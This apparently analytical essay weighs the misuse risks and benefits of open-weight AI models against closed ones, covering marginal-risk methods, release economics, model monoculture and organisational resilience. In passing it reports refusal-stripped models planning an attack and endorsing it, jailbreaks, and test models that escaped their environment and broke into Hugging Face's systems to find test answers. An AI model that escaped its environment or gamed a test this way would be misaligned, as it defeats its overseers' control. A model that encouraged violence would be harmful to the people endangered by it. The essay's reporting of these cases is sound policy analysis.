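2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models. It is already considerable. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* finds that guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Attackers often prefer simple methods because they are dependable.
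3. List the defences that already exist. Many countries restrict the sale of chemicals used in explosives, and shopkeepers, relatives and informants sometimes alert the police.
4. Look for evidence of extra risk. Compared with a search engine, AI models add something, since about a third of the answers in the terrorism benchmark went beyond what web searches would provide. Compared with a closed chatbot, the stripped model adds less, because federal investigators got help from four of those. Its clearest advantage for the attacker is that no provider sees the conversation.
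5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the extra risk. Nobody can recall the model, but the attacker still has to buy materials and assemble the device. The existing defences work at those stages whichever model he used.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. This analysis assumes that closed chatbots will stay fairly easy to misuse. If their safeguards improve, the marginal risk of open-weight models will rise even if those models don't change.

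On present evidence, the marginal risk in this example looks small when the baseline is closed chatbots and larger when it is search engines. People who disagree about open weights often choose different baselines without saying so. Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stressed that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show an increased risk.

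They also analysed two harms themselves. For sexual images made without consent, they judged the marginal risk considerable and the defences poor. Offenders already had photo-editing software, but open-weight models let people without editing skills produce images of a chosen victim. Generators already in circulation would remain usable whatever developers did in future, so the best remaining options were to act against models tailored to making such images and to limit the images' spread.

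They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had specialised tools, defenders could use the same models, and the team knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with an open-weight model. A closed provider would also struggle to tell an attacker's search from a defender's.

That judgement dates from early 2024 and needs reassessing. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 can now attempt long attacks on simulated networks, a much more serious ability than finding a single flaw. Defenders have better models too, so it isn't obvious which way the judgement would change.

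The framework has acknowledged limits. It doesn't weigh the benefits of publishing a model against the risks, and it can't assess a kind of misuse that nobody has thought of.

### Is the information available anyway?

People who think the marginal risk is low often argue that a determined person could find the same information online. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a model adds no new biological risk if it repeats what is on Wikipedia. They cite two 2024 studies in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. But the models in those studies were far weaker than today's.

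Tech Against Terrorism objects that information is only part of what a chatbot provides. Unlike a manual, a chatbot can adapt its answers to the materials a person has, correct his misunderstandings and help him justify his choice of target. It can do this in private over several weeks, and many small pieces of help can add up even if none is decisive.

Unlike a search engine, a chatbot can also encourage a would-be attacker. Samuel Hunter, who directs academic research at NCITE, told NPR that this encouragement worries him more than the instructions do, especially when the user has no other social connections. At a demonstration for Congress in September, a staff member had an abliterated model plan an attack and then asked whether to carry it out. The model answered yes.

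The demonstrations are weaker evidence than they seem. At an earlier one, in April, the chair of the House Homeland Security Committee asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds, according to NCITE. Nobody reports having checked whether the plan would work, and nobody has measured whether a model's encouragement makes a real attack more likely.

The objection defeats the comparison with search engines, but much of it applies equally to closed chatbots. They too tailor their answers and keep a conversation going for weeks, and some parents have accused them of encouraging children to harm themselves. A self-hosted model adds privacy from any provider and, if someone has removed its refusals, a guarantee that it will not refuse the user.

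How much that privacy matters depends on whether offenders care about it. Extremists who share a ChatGPT subscription evidently don't care much now. That could change if more of them learn that chatbot records have helped to convict people, or if closed providers get better at spotting offenders.

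## Does legitimate demand increase what malicious users can get?

A fraudster can download Kimi K3.1 Pro whether or not any bank uses it. Legitimate demand therefore helps him only if it changes which models developers publish, how capable those models are, how cheap and easy they are to run, or what the law allows, or if it pushes closed providers to relax their safeguards. Demand seems to help pay for new open-weight models, but most of the money comes from customers who want cheap, capable AI, and little from those who fear losing access.

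### Where demand enters

The extra misuse that an open-weight model causes is roughly

extra misuse = *N* × *b* × *u*

Here *N* is the number of malicious users, *b* is the share of them for whom an open-weight model is the best option, and *u* is its uplift over their next best option. Suppose *N* is 10,000, *b* is 20%, and *u* is 0.05 more successful crimes per person each year. The model then adds 10,000 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 100 crimes a year. The table, also using invented numbers, gives the change in that total in four cases.

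| What legitimate demand changes | Calculation | Additional crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because companies adopt a model that is already public | None needed | 0 |
| Easier software raises *b* from 20% to 25% | 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 | 25 a year |
| A developer publishes a stronger model, with a *u* of 0.08, that nobody would otherwise have matched | 10,000 × 0.20 × 0.03 | 60 a year |
| A developer publishes the same stronger model two months before a rival would have | 60 × 2/12 | 10 in total |

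The number of malicious users hardly depends on legitimate demand, since a hospital's choice of software doesn't lead people to commit crimes. The other two quantities, *b* and *u*, can change even if legitimate demand stays the same. A criminal's next best option might be an older open-weight model, a jailbroken closed chatbot or a stolen account. If closed providers improve their safeguards, the jailbroken chatbot becomes less useful, and *b* and *u* rise.

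The formula leaves out the possibility that closed providers relax their safeguards to keep customers. The open-weight model's advantage would then shrink and *u* would fall, but total crime may still rise because the closed models would help criminals more.

### How far behind open-weight models are

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to find when a closed model had first matched each open-weight model. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

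Most other measurements give a longer delay. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average delay of four months between January and May 2026. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, from June, about as capable overall as a closed model from the previous December. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a delay of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers tune their models to tests they can see.

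There is no clear sign that the general gap is closing. Raschka calculated how far behind several leading models were on the day their weights came out:

- Llama 3.1 405B: 71 days
- DeepSeek-R1: 130 days
- Kimi K3: 95 days
- Kimi K3.1 Pro: 64 days

K3.1 Pro's gap of 64 days is the shortest, but Llama came close in 2024. The gap also grows between releases, which is why K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind to 93 within a month. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

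For cyberattacks, AISI did find that the gap between open-weight and closed models had narrowed, from 6–10 months for models released in most of 2025 to 4–7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It cautioned that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. Barry later measured Z.AI's GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and put the gap near the top of AISI's 4–7 month range. The two organisations use different tests, so the gap may not have widened again.

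Even if the gap stays the same, criminals get better models every few months. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them.

### Who pays for the next release

Moonshot gives its weights away and sells access to the same models. More than 70% of its revenue comes from its programming interface, according to the newsletter China AI Dispatch. Sacra's company profile *Moonshot AI* puts Moonshot's annualised revenue at $200 million in April 2026 and $300 million in June, before Kimi K3 came out.

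Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains why publishing the weights may help this business. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, argues that open weights let other companies serve the customers that Moonshot can't. American export controls have left Chinese developers short of chips, and Chan thinks this shortage makes the strategy more attractive but doesn't fully explain it. Moonshot did not answer the magazine's questions, so this account of its motives comes from an outsider.

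If Chan is right, legitimate demand encourages releases. But a bank that downloads K3 and runs it on its own servers may pay Moonshot nothing. The revenue comes from customers who use Moonshot's service and so still depend on a provider. They may have chosen K3 partly because they could take it elsewhere, though cost is often a stronger reason. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* that renting closed models helped push the gross margin of the legal AI company Harvey from about 50% to minus 50% in six months. The margin turned positive after Harvey built a model on K3 and made other changes.

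Z.AI's accounts allow a more direct test because they separate hosted use from on-premises sales, in which the company installs a model on the customer's own systems. Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* attributes early on-premises sales partly to data security, compliance and "autonomous control", which is close to what buyers seeking independence from providers want. The on-premises share of revenue fell from 73.7% in 2025 to 13.5% in the first half of 2026. Z.AI had deliberately scaled back this business.

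Z.AI's on-premises revenue fell in amount as well as in share. Revenue from its API and related services rose from RMB 29 million in the first half of 2025 to RMB 825 million in the first half of 2026, while all other revenue fell from about RMB 162 million to RMB 129 million. Even if on-premises sales had been pure profit, they would have covered only about 6% of the RMB 2.13 billion that Z.AI spent on research and development in the first half of 2026. Z.AI still kept publishing the weights of its leading models, including GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

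Buyers who wanted control mattered more to Z.AI when it was smaller. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* examined the company's IPO prospectus, issued when it was called Zhipu. In the first nine months of 2025, telecommunications companies and other public-sector clients accounted for 43% of its on-premises revenue. Zhipu also earned about $2.6 million from installing models in Malaysia and Singapore and was helping to build national AI platforms in Southeast Asia. That income was small compared with the cost of research, but it probably helped the young company win investors.

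Investors now cover most of Z.AI's research costs, since its gross profit in the first half of 2026 was only 12% of its research spending. The company's market value rose from $7 billion in January to $65 billion in July, according to CAISI. Investors presumably expect many more customers, so adoption can help pay for future models before it produces much revenue. But better models also create demand. Z.AI writes that every sharp rise in its revenue followed an improvement in its models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about the whole market in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* They say that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

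### Other reasons to publish weights

**National strategy** gives Chinese developers a reason to publish that has little to do with foreign buyers' worries. Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that eleven large investors, including state-owned funds from Beijing, bought 70% of the shares in Z.AI's initial offering. A company with such backers has reasons to follow the official line, though neither fact proves that the government told a developer to publish its weights.

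Much of Nvidia's interest in open-weight models comes from hardware sales. The models run on its chips, so it earns money when more people use them, whatever their reasons. Nvidia also publishes its own models, and Constantin reports that the medical company Abridge is building on one of them.

Competition between countries is another motive. Amazon pitched Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026). DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have used cheap open-weight models to undercut American rivals.

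Mistral appeals most openly to customers' wish for independence. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, spent July 2026 warning European buyers that closed models give providers immense leverage over customers, and cited Anthropic's decision to cut off the coding company Windsurf. Fear of losing access may well help fund Mistral's models. But Moonshot publishes the strongest open-weight model, so Mistral's customers have less influence on the best model a criminal can download.

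A developer whose open models are popular may still stop releasing the weights of its best ones. Meta helped to popularise open weights with Llama, and Alibaba's Qwen models have many users. Yet Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an interface.

Losing one group of buyers would probably change little, because many developers publish for different reasons. If no Chinese developer had published anything, the best open-weight model in Raschka's comparison would have been Ergo, which was 84 days further behind than K3.1 Pro. (Amazon might not have released Ergo without Chinese competition, in which case the difference would have been larger.) Buyers who fear losing access have much less influence than the whole Chinese industry. If there were a one-in-twenty chance that they caused the developer to publish the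 stronger model in the invented example, they would add an expected 3 crimes a year rather than 60.

Foreign customers may also make releases somewhat safer, and Moonshot's decision to curb K3.1 Pro's hacking ability could be an example. More than 70% of Moonshot's new users after K3's launch came from outside China, according to Sacra, so it had a lot to lose if foreign governments banned its models. But Moonshot may have had other reasons, and the change does not address misuse for fraud or biological weapons.

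### Cheaper hosting and easier self-hosting

Hosted open-weight models have become much cheaper to run, and legitimate demand gives developers an obvious reason to cut costs. Z.AI reports that its cost per token fell by 80% in the first half of 2026. It then released GLM-5.3-Flash, which it says outperforms GLM-5.2 at a tenth of the price. These savings came from engineering for its own service, which runs on more than 100,000 Chinese chips. A criminal who rents the model from Z.AI also pays less, but Z.AI can still see their requests and ban them.

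Self-hosting the strongest models still takes large servers and, according to the stockbroker KGI (2026), a professional engineering team. Organisations that pay for both don't make the models easier for an amateur to run, although the software they pay for might help a well-funded criminal group.

Smaller models are more useful to an amateur, and they improve quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best AI systems within a year. Hobbyists and app developers probably create more demand than banks do for models of this size, because banks don't need their models to run on consumer hardware. If easier self-hosting has made open-weight models the best option for a larger share of criminals, organisations seeking resilience are unlikely to be the main cause.

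### Opposition to legal limits

In July 2026, after Moonshot unveiled K3, the Trump administration considered banning Chinese open-weight models. Shepard (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that Nvidia and Microsoft led a public letter supporting open weights, which Meta and Palantir also signed. OpenAI joined later. By September, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", according to Mozilla.

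It is unclear how much the letter contributed to that outcome. Anthropic did not sign it, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban, calling it protectionist and ineffective. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, argues that everyone who took a position had a business interest. Nvidia wants to sell chips. Replit, which builds products on other companies' models, wants lower prices, and OpenAI may fear that the government will start deciding which models companies can offer. These companies would have had reasons to object even if no customer had worried about being cut off.

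A ban would have done little to stop criminals, since they could have kept their copies or downloaded new ones abroad. It would mainly have stopped American inference providers from serving the models, and those providers can at least monitor their users. The larger risk is that the same companies will oppose rules that could work, such as mandatory safety tests before developers publish weights. A law that forced developers to fix or withhold dangerous models would affect what every criminal could download. Amodei supports stronger testing of both open and closed models.

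Banks, hospitals and ministries that depend on open-weight models would strengthen that opposition, because a rule that threatened their supply would do visible harm. They might accept a rule that only delayed new releases, since they could keep using the models they already had. Their influence could become important, but so far technology companies have led the opposition.

### Concessions by closed providers

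Closed providers have loosened their monitoring to keep business customers. After customers objected to Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable without retention for a time. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that OpenAI meanwhile saw an opening to win customers. In August, OpenAI repeated its offer to keep none of its business customers' data. Some customers were also looking at open-weight models, but Anthropic would have faced pressure from OpenAI even if those models had not existed.

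This concession doesn't help most malicious users, because an ordinary fraudster can't get an enterprise agreement. It does help a dishonest employee of an eligible company, or someone who steals that company's credentials.

There is less evidence that providers have weakened their filters to keep customers, and Fable 5 returned in July with a stricter filter. Anthropic could risk annoying some customers because its models were better. According to Constantin, it showed a slide at an investor forum about startups that build their own models and pointed out that Harvey still needs Claude Opus for its hardest tasks. If open-weight models become good enough for those tasks, a closed provider that keeps strict safeguards will risk losing more customers.

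## Does a more diverse supply of AI improve safety?

Many supporters of open-weight models think that relying on a few closed providers is itself unsafe. If they are right, a bank that gives up a closed provider's safeguards might still help make AI safer overall. But "safety" means at least three things in this argument. Having more suppliers makes it easier to keep a service running. It may also limit how many people one model's faults affect, though by less than one would expect. It does little to prevent misuse, except by giving defenders a model they can use.

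### The July 2026 letter

While the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, 25 companies and other organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter, dated 24 July, is mostly about competition, cost and customers' control over their technology. The signatories also make three claims about safety:

- Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and concentrating AI in a few of them creates "single points of failure".
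- If many people can examine a model, they will find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, as happened with open-source software.
- Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability.

The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They don't think this justifies a ban.

Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signatories of the letter by 2 August. Many of them make money when people use open-weight models. A later copy of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists the chip makers AMD and Intel, inference providers such as Fireworks and Together AI, and dozens of companies that build products on other people's models.

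Google and OpenAI also signed, although they mainly sell closed models. Their support is less persuasive because OpenAI had seemed to hold the opposite view days earlier. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as both critical of open models. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean W. Ball, had called a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI's signature is probably better evidence that it opposed a government ban than that it thinks open weights are safer.

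### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He agreed with the signatories that open weights give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

He disagreed about safety, doubting that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely. He also stressed that nobody can withdraw published weights and that their use is very hard to monitor. He proposed mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

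Amodei also pointed out that banning use by American businesses would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He was implicitly separating the direct effect of demand from the indirect one, and saying that the danger comes from what malicious users can download.

Anthropic has as much at stake commercially as the signatories. It was the only leading American developer that refused to sign, and it was preparing to go public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). It has never released an open-weight model, so it could lose business whenever a customer switches to one. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argues that the company opposes a ban only in name, because it wants to ban what makes the models good. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, adds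 that Anthropic made the letter's argument on its own behalf in June, when the government forced it to switch off Fable 5.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's worries about cyberattacks credible, but warns that restricting access could favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on every side has kept the debate shallow. The arguments therefore need testing against evidence other than the parties' own statements.

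### Keeping a service running

The claim about single points of failure is most convincing for continuity of service. Suppose two AI services are each down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down at once for about 13 minutes a year. But failures can have a common cause, and in September ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at the same time for 93 minutes.

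A second closed provider is enough for most failures, so an organisation can get most of this benefit without open weights. If that provider is based outside the United States, it might also protect against an order from the US government.

Open weights add two kinds of protection. Several inference providers can serve the same model, so a customer can change supplier without testing a new model. An organisation can also run the model where there is no reliable connection. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, which needs answers faster than a distant data centre can return them and should keep working if the network fails.

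However, the supply of open-weight models is also partly centralised. Most people download weights from Hugging Face, and in July 2026 an AI agent broke into some of its internal systems. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). If an intruder did alter a popular model file, they could affect many organisations at once, including those that self-host to avoid depending on a provider.

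### When different models make the same mistakes

Suppliers that never fail at the same time may still give the same wrong answers. Researchers call this problem algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising it. They showed in 2021 that a shared scoring method can look best to each decision-maker but still leave society worse off than less accurate, independent judgements would, because everyone using it makes the same mistakes.

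The effect is easy to see when many users rely on one model. If the errors of *N* forecasters have an average correlation of *ρ*, together they are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between agents that used the same model. Ten such agents are therefore worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent ones. The models included Mistral, Llama and GLM-4, all of which have open weights. A thousand hospitals that each host their own copy of one model have a thousand separate servers but only one set of faults.

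Choosing different models should help, but probably not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random picks. After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies. More accurate models agreed more, even when they had different developers and designs. A bank that uses a second leading model to check the first therefore gets a less independent check than it might expect.

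Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews, but in the simulation about 20% got none. Some agreement between models is desirable because good models should all reject an unsuitable applicant, so 0.3% isn't a realistic target.

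Differences in question difficulty may also explain some of the agreement on test questions. Two models that both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will often agree even if they share no particular fault. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed answers from the same public collections and adjusted for the difficulty of each question. The excess agreement then shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

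However, the estimates of difficulty came from the models themselves. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, although those models presumably have a lot in common. If all of them got a question wrong, it was treated as hard. The excess agreement reappeared as the team added models from other companies. This method may not reveal a fault that all the models in a collection share, and the team could not tell which explanation was right.

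These studies did not test for shared weaknesses in safeguards, which matter more for misuse than shared mistakes in exams. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to probe directly because the provider monitors their use, and developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws. Demand for cheap open-weight models can also reduce diversity, since much of OpenRouter's traffic now goes to a single DeepSeek model.

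### Finding flaws and fixing them

Researchers have learned a lot from having models' weights. Arditi and colleagues, for example, could not have found the internal signal behind refusals through a chatbot's website. Nearly all the experiments on tamper resistance used downloaded models. CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but it could run only a few tests on Kimi K3 because of how that model was hosted. Kim and colleagues could measure the effect of a shared design only in open models, because developers of closed models don't publish the details of their designs.

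It is much harder to find a case in which outsiders repaired an open-weight model and most of its users received the repair. DeepSeek, for example, left V4-Pro open to a jailbreak that was already public and had worked on the previous version. By contrast, Amazon's researchers found a flaw in Fable 5, and users noticed excessive flattery in GPT-4o. Neither discovery required access to the weights, and the providers corrected both problems for every customer within weeks.

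The comparison with open-source software is therefore weaker than the letter's signatories suggest. A programmer can find a faulty line in source code and propose a fix, but nobody can identify a model's dangerous tendencies by reading its trillion weights, and developers usually withhold the training data that might explain them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that open weights make it more likely that somebody will find a harmful flaw, but adds that this is "not guaranteed".

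The bigger difference is whether the person who has to install a fix benefits from it. Users of open-source software can also ignore a security update, but they usually have a good reason to install it because it protects them. The same is true of some fixes to models, such as one that stops a hospital's AI agent from obeying instructions hidden in an email. But a fix that strengthens a model's refusals is meant to restrain the user. A fraudster has no reason to replace a model that helps him with one that won't, and nobody can make him do it. The analogy with open-source software therefore applies to flaws that hurt the user, but not to misuse by the user.

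The signatories are right that closed models can fail without outsiders seeing it. The agent that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from an internal test. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, report that Anthropic's models also escaped from internal tests. But OpenAI had not yet released one of its models in any form, and publishing the weights of finished products would not have shown outsiders how the company ran its test. Independent inspection of developers' testing would address this problem more directly.

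### Do defenders need open weights?

The attack on Hugging Face is also the best evidence for the claim about defenders. OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, could attack computer systems, and had reduced their refusals for the test. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one connection out of their test environment. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers, in an intrusion that lasted about four days.

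Hugging Face staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and first sent the data to leading closed models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Brookings quotes another Hugging Face post that identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Self-hosting also kept the logs, which contained stolen credentials, inside the company.

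Hugging Face's business depends on open-weight models, and it signed the July letter, but it wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised having a capable model ready to run before an attack happens. Rob T. Lee, who wrote the account for SANS and helped write a longer post-mortem, gives the same advice.

The Hugging Face case doesn't support the letter's claim that defenders need capabilities comparable to attackers'. GLM-5.2 was well behind the best closed models, and probably further behind the unreleased model in the attack. Hugging Face needed a model that could read logs and wouldn't refuse to. For other defensive work, such as finding flaws before criminals do, a stronger closed model may be more useful.

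A closed provider could have met Hugging Face's need by relaxing its filters for verified responders, as OpenAI does for approved security professionals. But a company has to arrange this access before an attack, and the provider can become unable to offer it, as the partners who used Mythos 5 for defensive work found in June. Defenders therefore have good reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve, even if they prefer a closed one.

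One well-documented incident can't show whether defenders gain more than attackers. GLM-5.2 was as available to criminals as to Hugging Face. In late September, Anthropic argued in a report that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers it uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

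The balance between attackers and defenders also differs between threats. In cybersecurity, a defender can use a model to find a flaw and fix it the same day. Amodei worries that biology is far less favourable for defenders, because a capable model might help someone quickly make a dangerous virus from widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences take years to develop and distribute. Giving every hospital the same model would not remove that delay. His example depends on future models having this ability, so he wants tests to determine whether they do.

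### Concentrated power

Some people would want open weights even if they made misuse somewhat easier. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for them is preventing a mass concentration of power. Stanford and Princeton researchers argued in 2023 that open weights curb market concentration and allow independent scrutiny, according to ComplexDiscovery. Brookings says a few dominant companies could influence regulation to keep competitors out.

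This power extends to research. When METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, for example, OpenAI had the right to approve what METR published. A researcher who has downloaded a model needs no such permission. Users of a closed model must also accept its provider's rules, including any the provider adopts later. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes open weights as the only way an AI can truly be the user's property.

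But open weights only partly disperse power. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a few companies decide which models exist and whether to publish them. People who download a model can keep using it but, as Astral Codex Ten points out, can't turn it into the next leading one without enormous computing power. They also need chips, which gives Nvidia influence too. Scott (2026) criticizes the industry more broadly in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, arguing that its seemingly opposed positions lead to the same future.

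Amodei worries most about power in the hands of authoritarian governments, and he thinks that danger does not depend on whether their models have open weights. A state could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army. More open-weight models would not prevent that, and he would rather restrict the sale of advanced chips.

### More suppliers and the prevention of misuse

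A diverse supply helps a hospital because it needs only one supplier that works. A malicious user likewise needs only one model that will help him. If model *i* agrees to a harmful request with probability *h*ᵢ, and the models decide independently, the chance that at least one of *n* models agrees is

1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₙ)

Variety among models helps guard against shared mistakes, but it also makes it easier for a persistent person to find a model that will comply with a harmful request. If five models each comply with 20% of harmful requests, independently of one another, the chance that at least one will comply with a given request is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If all five complied with exactly the same requests, the chance would stay at 20%.

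More closed providers would have this effect too, since a fraudster banned by one can try the next. But each provider can at least record his requests and close his account. The effect also shrinks as the number of models grows. A sixth model like the other five would raise the chance from 67% to 74%, and malicious users already have far more than six to choose from. Whether a new model is more capable or more permissive than the existing ones now matters more than how many models there are.

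The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) weighed these arguments in 2024. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compares three options: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring without mandatory restrictions. It left open the option of restricting access later, and acknowledged that its report offered little insight into future models. Open-weight models have since become far better at hacking.

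The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, is more recent but covers only evidence published before December 2025. It finds that open weights have significant benefits for research and for organisations with few resources, but make misuse harder to prevent and trace. It considers that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. Amodei says much the same about such models, so the practical disagreement is about where dangerous capability begins and who should test for it.

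An Astral Codex Ten post argues for waiting before restricting open-weight models. It predicts that the first serious crimes committed with them will be limited in scale and that governments will then act quickly. The argument also depends on closed models staying about six months ahead, which would give some warning. Waiting is reasonable for many cyberattacks, because victims can usually recover. It is riskier for biological weapons, and the post acknowledges that AI might improve too quickly for a small attack to come before a large one. A ban after the first attack would also come too late to contain the model the attacker used, since other people would already have copies.

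## Can an organisation be independent and keep the safeguards?

Most organisations can protect themselves against losing a provider while keeping nearly all their safeguards. They can use closed models for daily work, with a second provider as backup, and keep an open-weight model ready in case both become unavailable. An organisation gives up many more safeguards if it avoids providers altogether or lets no outsider see its requests.

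### Several closed providers

A simple program can send a request to a second provider when the first one doesn't answer. This covers most outages if the two providers don't share a data centre. It also gives the customer some bargaining power over prices. Every request still goes through a provider's filters and monitoring.

Using two American providers offers much less protection against the US government. The June order covered only two Anthropic models, so a customer with an OpenAI contract could have switched that evening. But at the end of June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials had to approve each partner, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). For a few days, most European customers probably couldn't use the newest models from either company, although older models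 still worked.

Suppose each of a customer's two providers has a 4% chance of a cut-off order in any year. If the orders were unrelated, the customer would lose both providers in 0.16% of years. If half the orders against one provider also covered the other, the customer would lose both in 2% of years, about 12 times as often.

The real chances are unknown. According to Just Security, the government may have no tool except one-off private orders unless it adopts broader safety rules, which makes the next order hard to predict. A second provider outside the United States, such as Mistral, would weaken the link, but the customer should test its safeguards first because two Mistral models did badly on the terrorism benchmark.

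### Closed models on local infrastructure

Governments and hospitals can also buy "sovereign" products that host a closed model locally. Forrester's *Sovereign AI Is About Control, Not Localization* warns that data location is only one consideration. Buyers also need to know who holds the encryption keys, who can operate the system and which country's law applies.

Microsoft lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud and revoke its access to them. This stops Microsoft from reading the data but doesn't keep the service running. Microsoft and Amazon also promise to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues take these promises as an admission that US law still applies to those services. Suing would also be a slow way to protect customers from an order like June's, which took effect immediately.

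Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is separate from its global network, and only EU residents operate it, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries. Meinhardt and colleagues think that partner-run clouds, such as S3NS and Bleu (a French joint venture built on Microsoft's technology), give stronger legal protection than Amazon's.

Protecting the cloud service doesn't necessarily protect access to the model, however. The June order concerned access to two models, not the data centres that ran them. A French operator could keep its servers running and still lose an American model if the US government forbade the developer to supply it. An installed copy on a disconnected system would probably keep working because nobody outside could switch it off, though the supplier might have to stop sending updates.

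The more a closed model is cut off from its developer, the less the developer can monitor its use. Only the local operator can monitor a fully disconnected copy, much as with self-hosting. The main remaining advantage over open weights is that the developer can keep the weights sealed, so the operator's employees can't easily remove the refusals.

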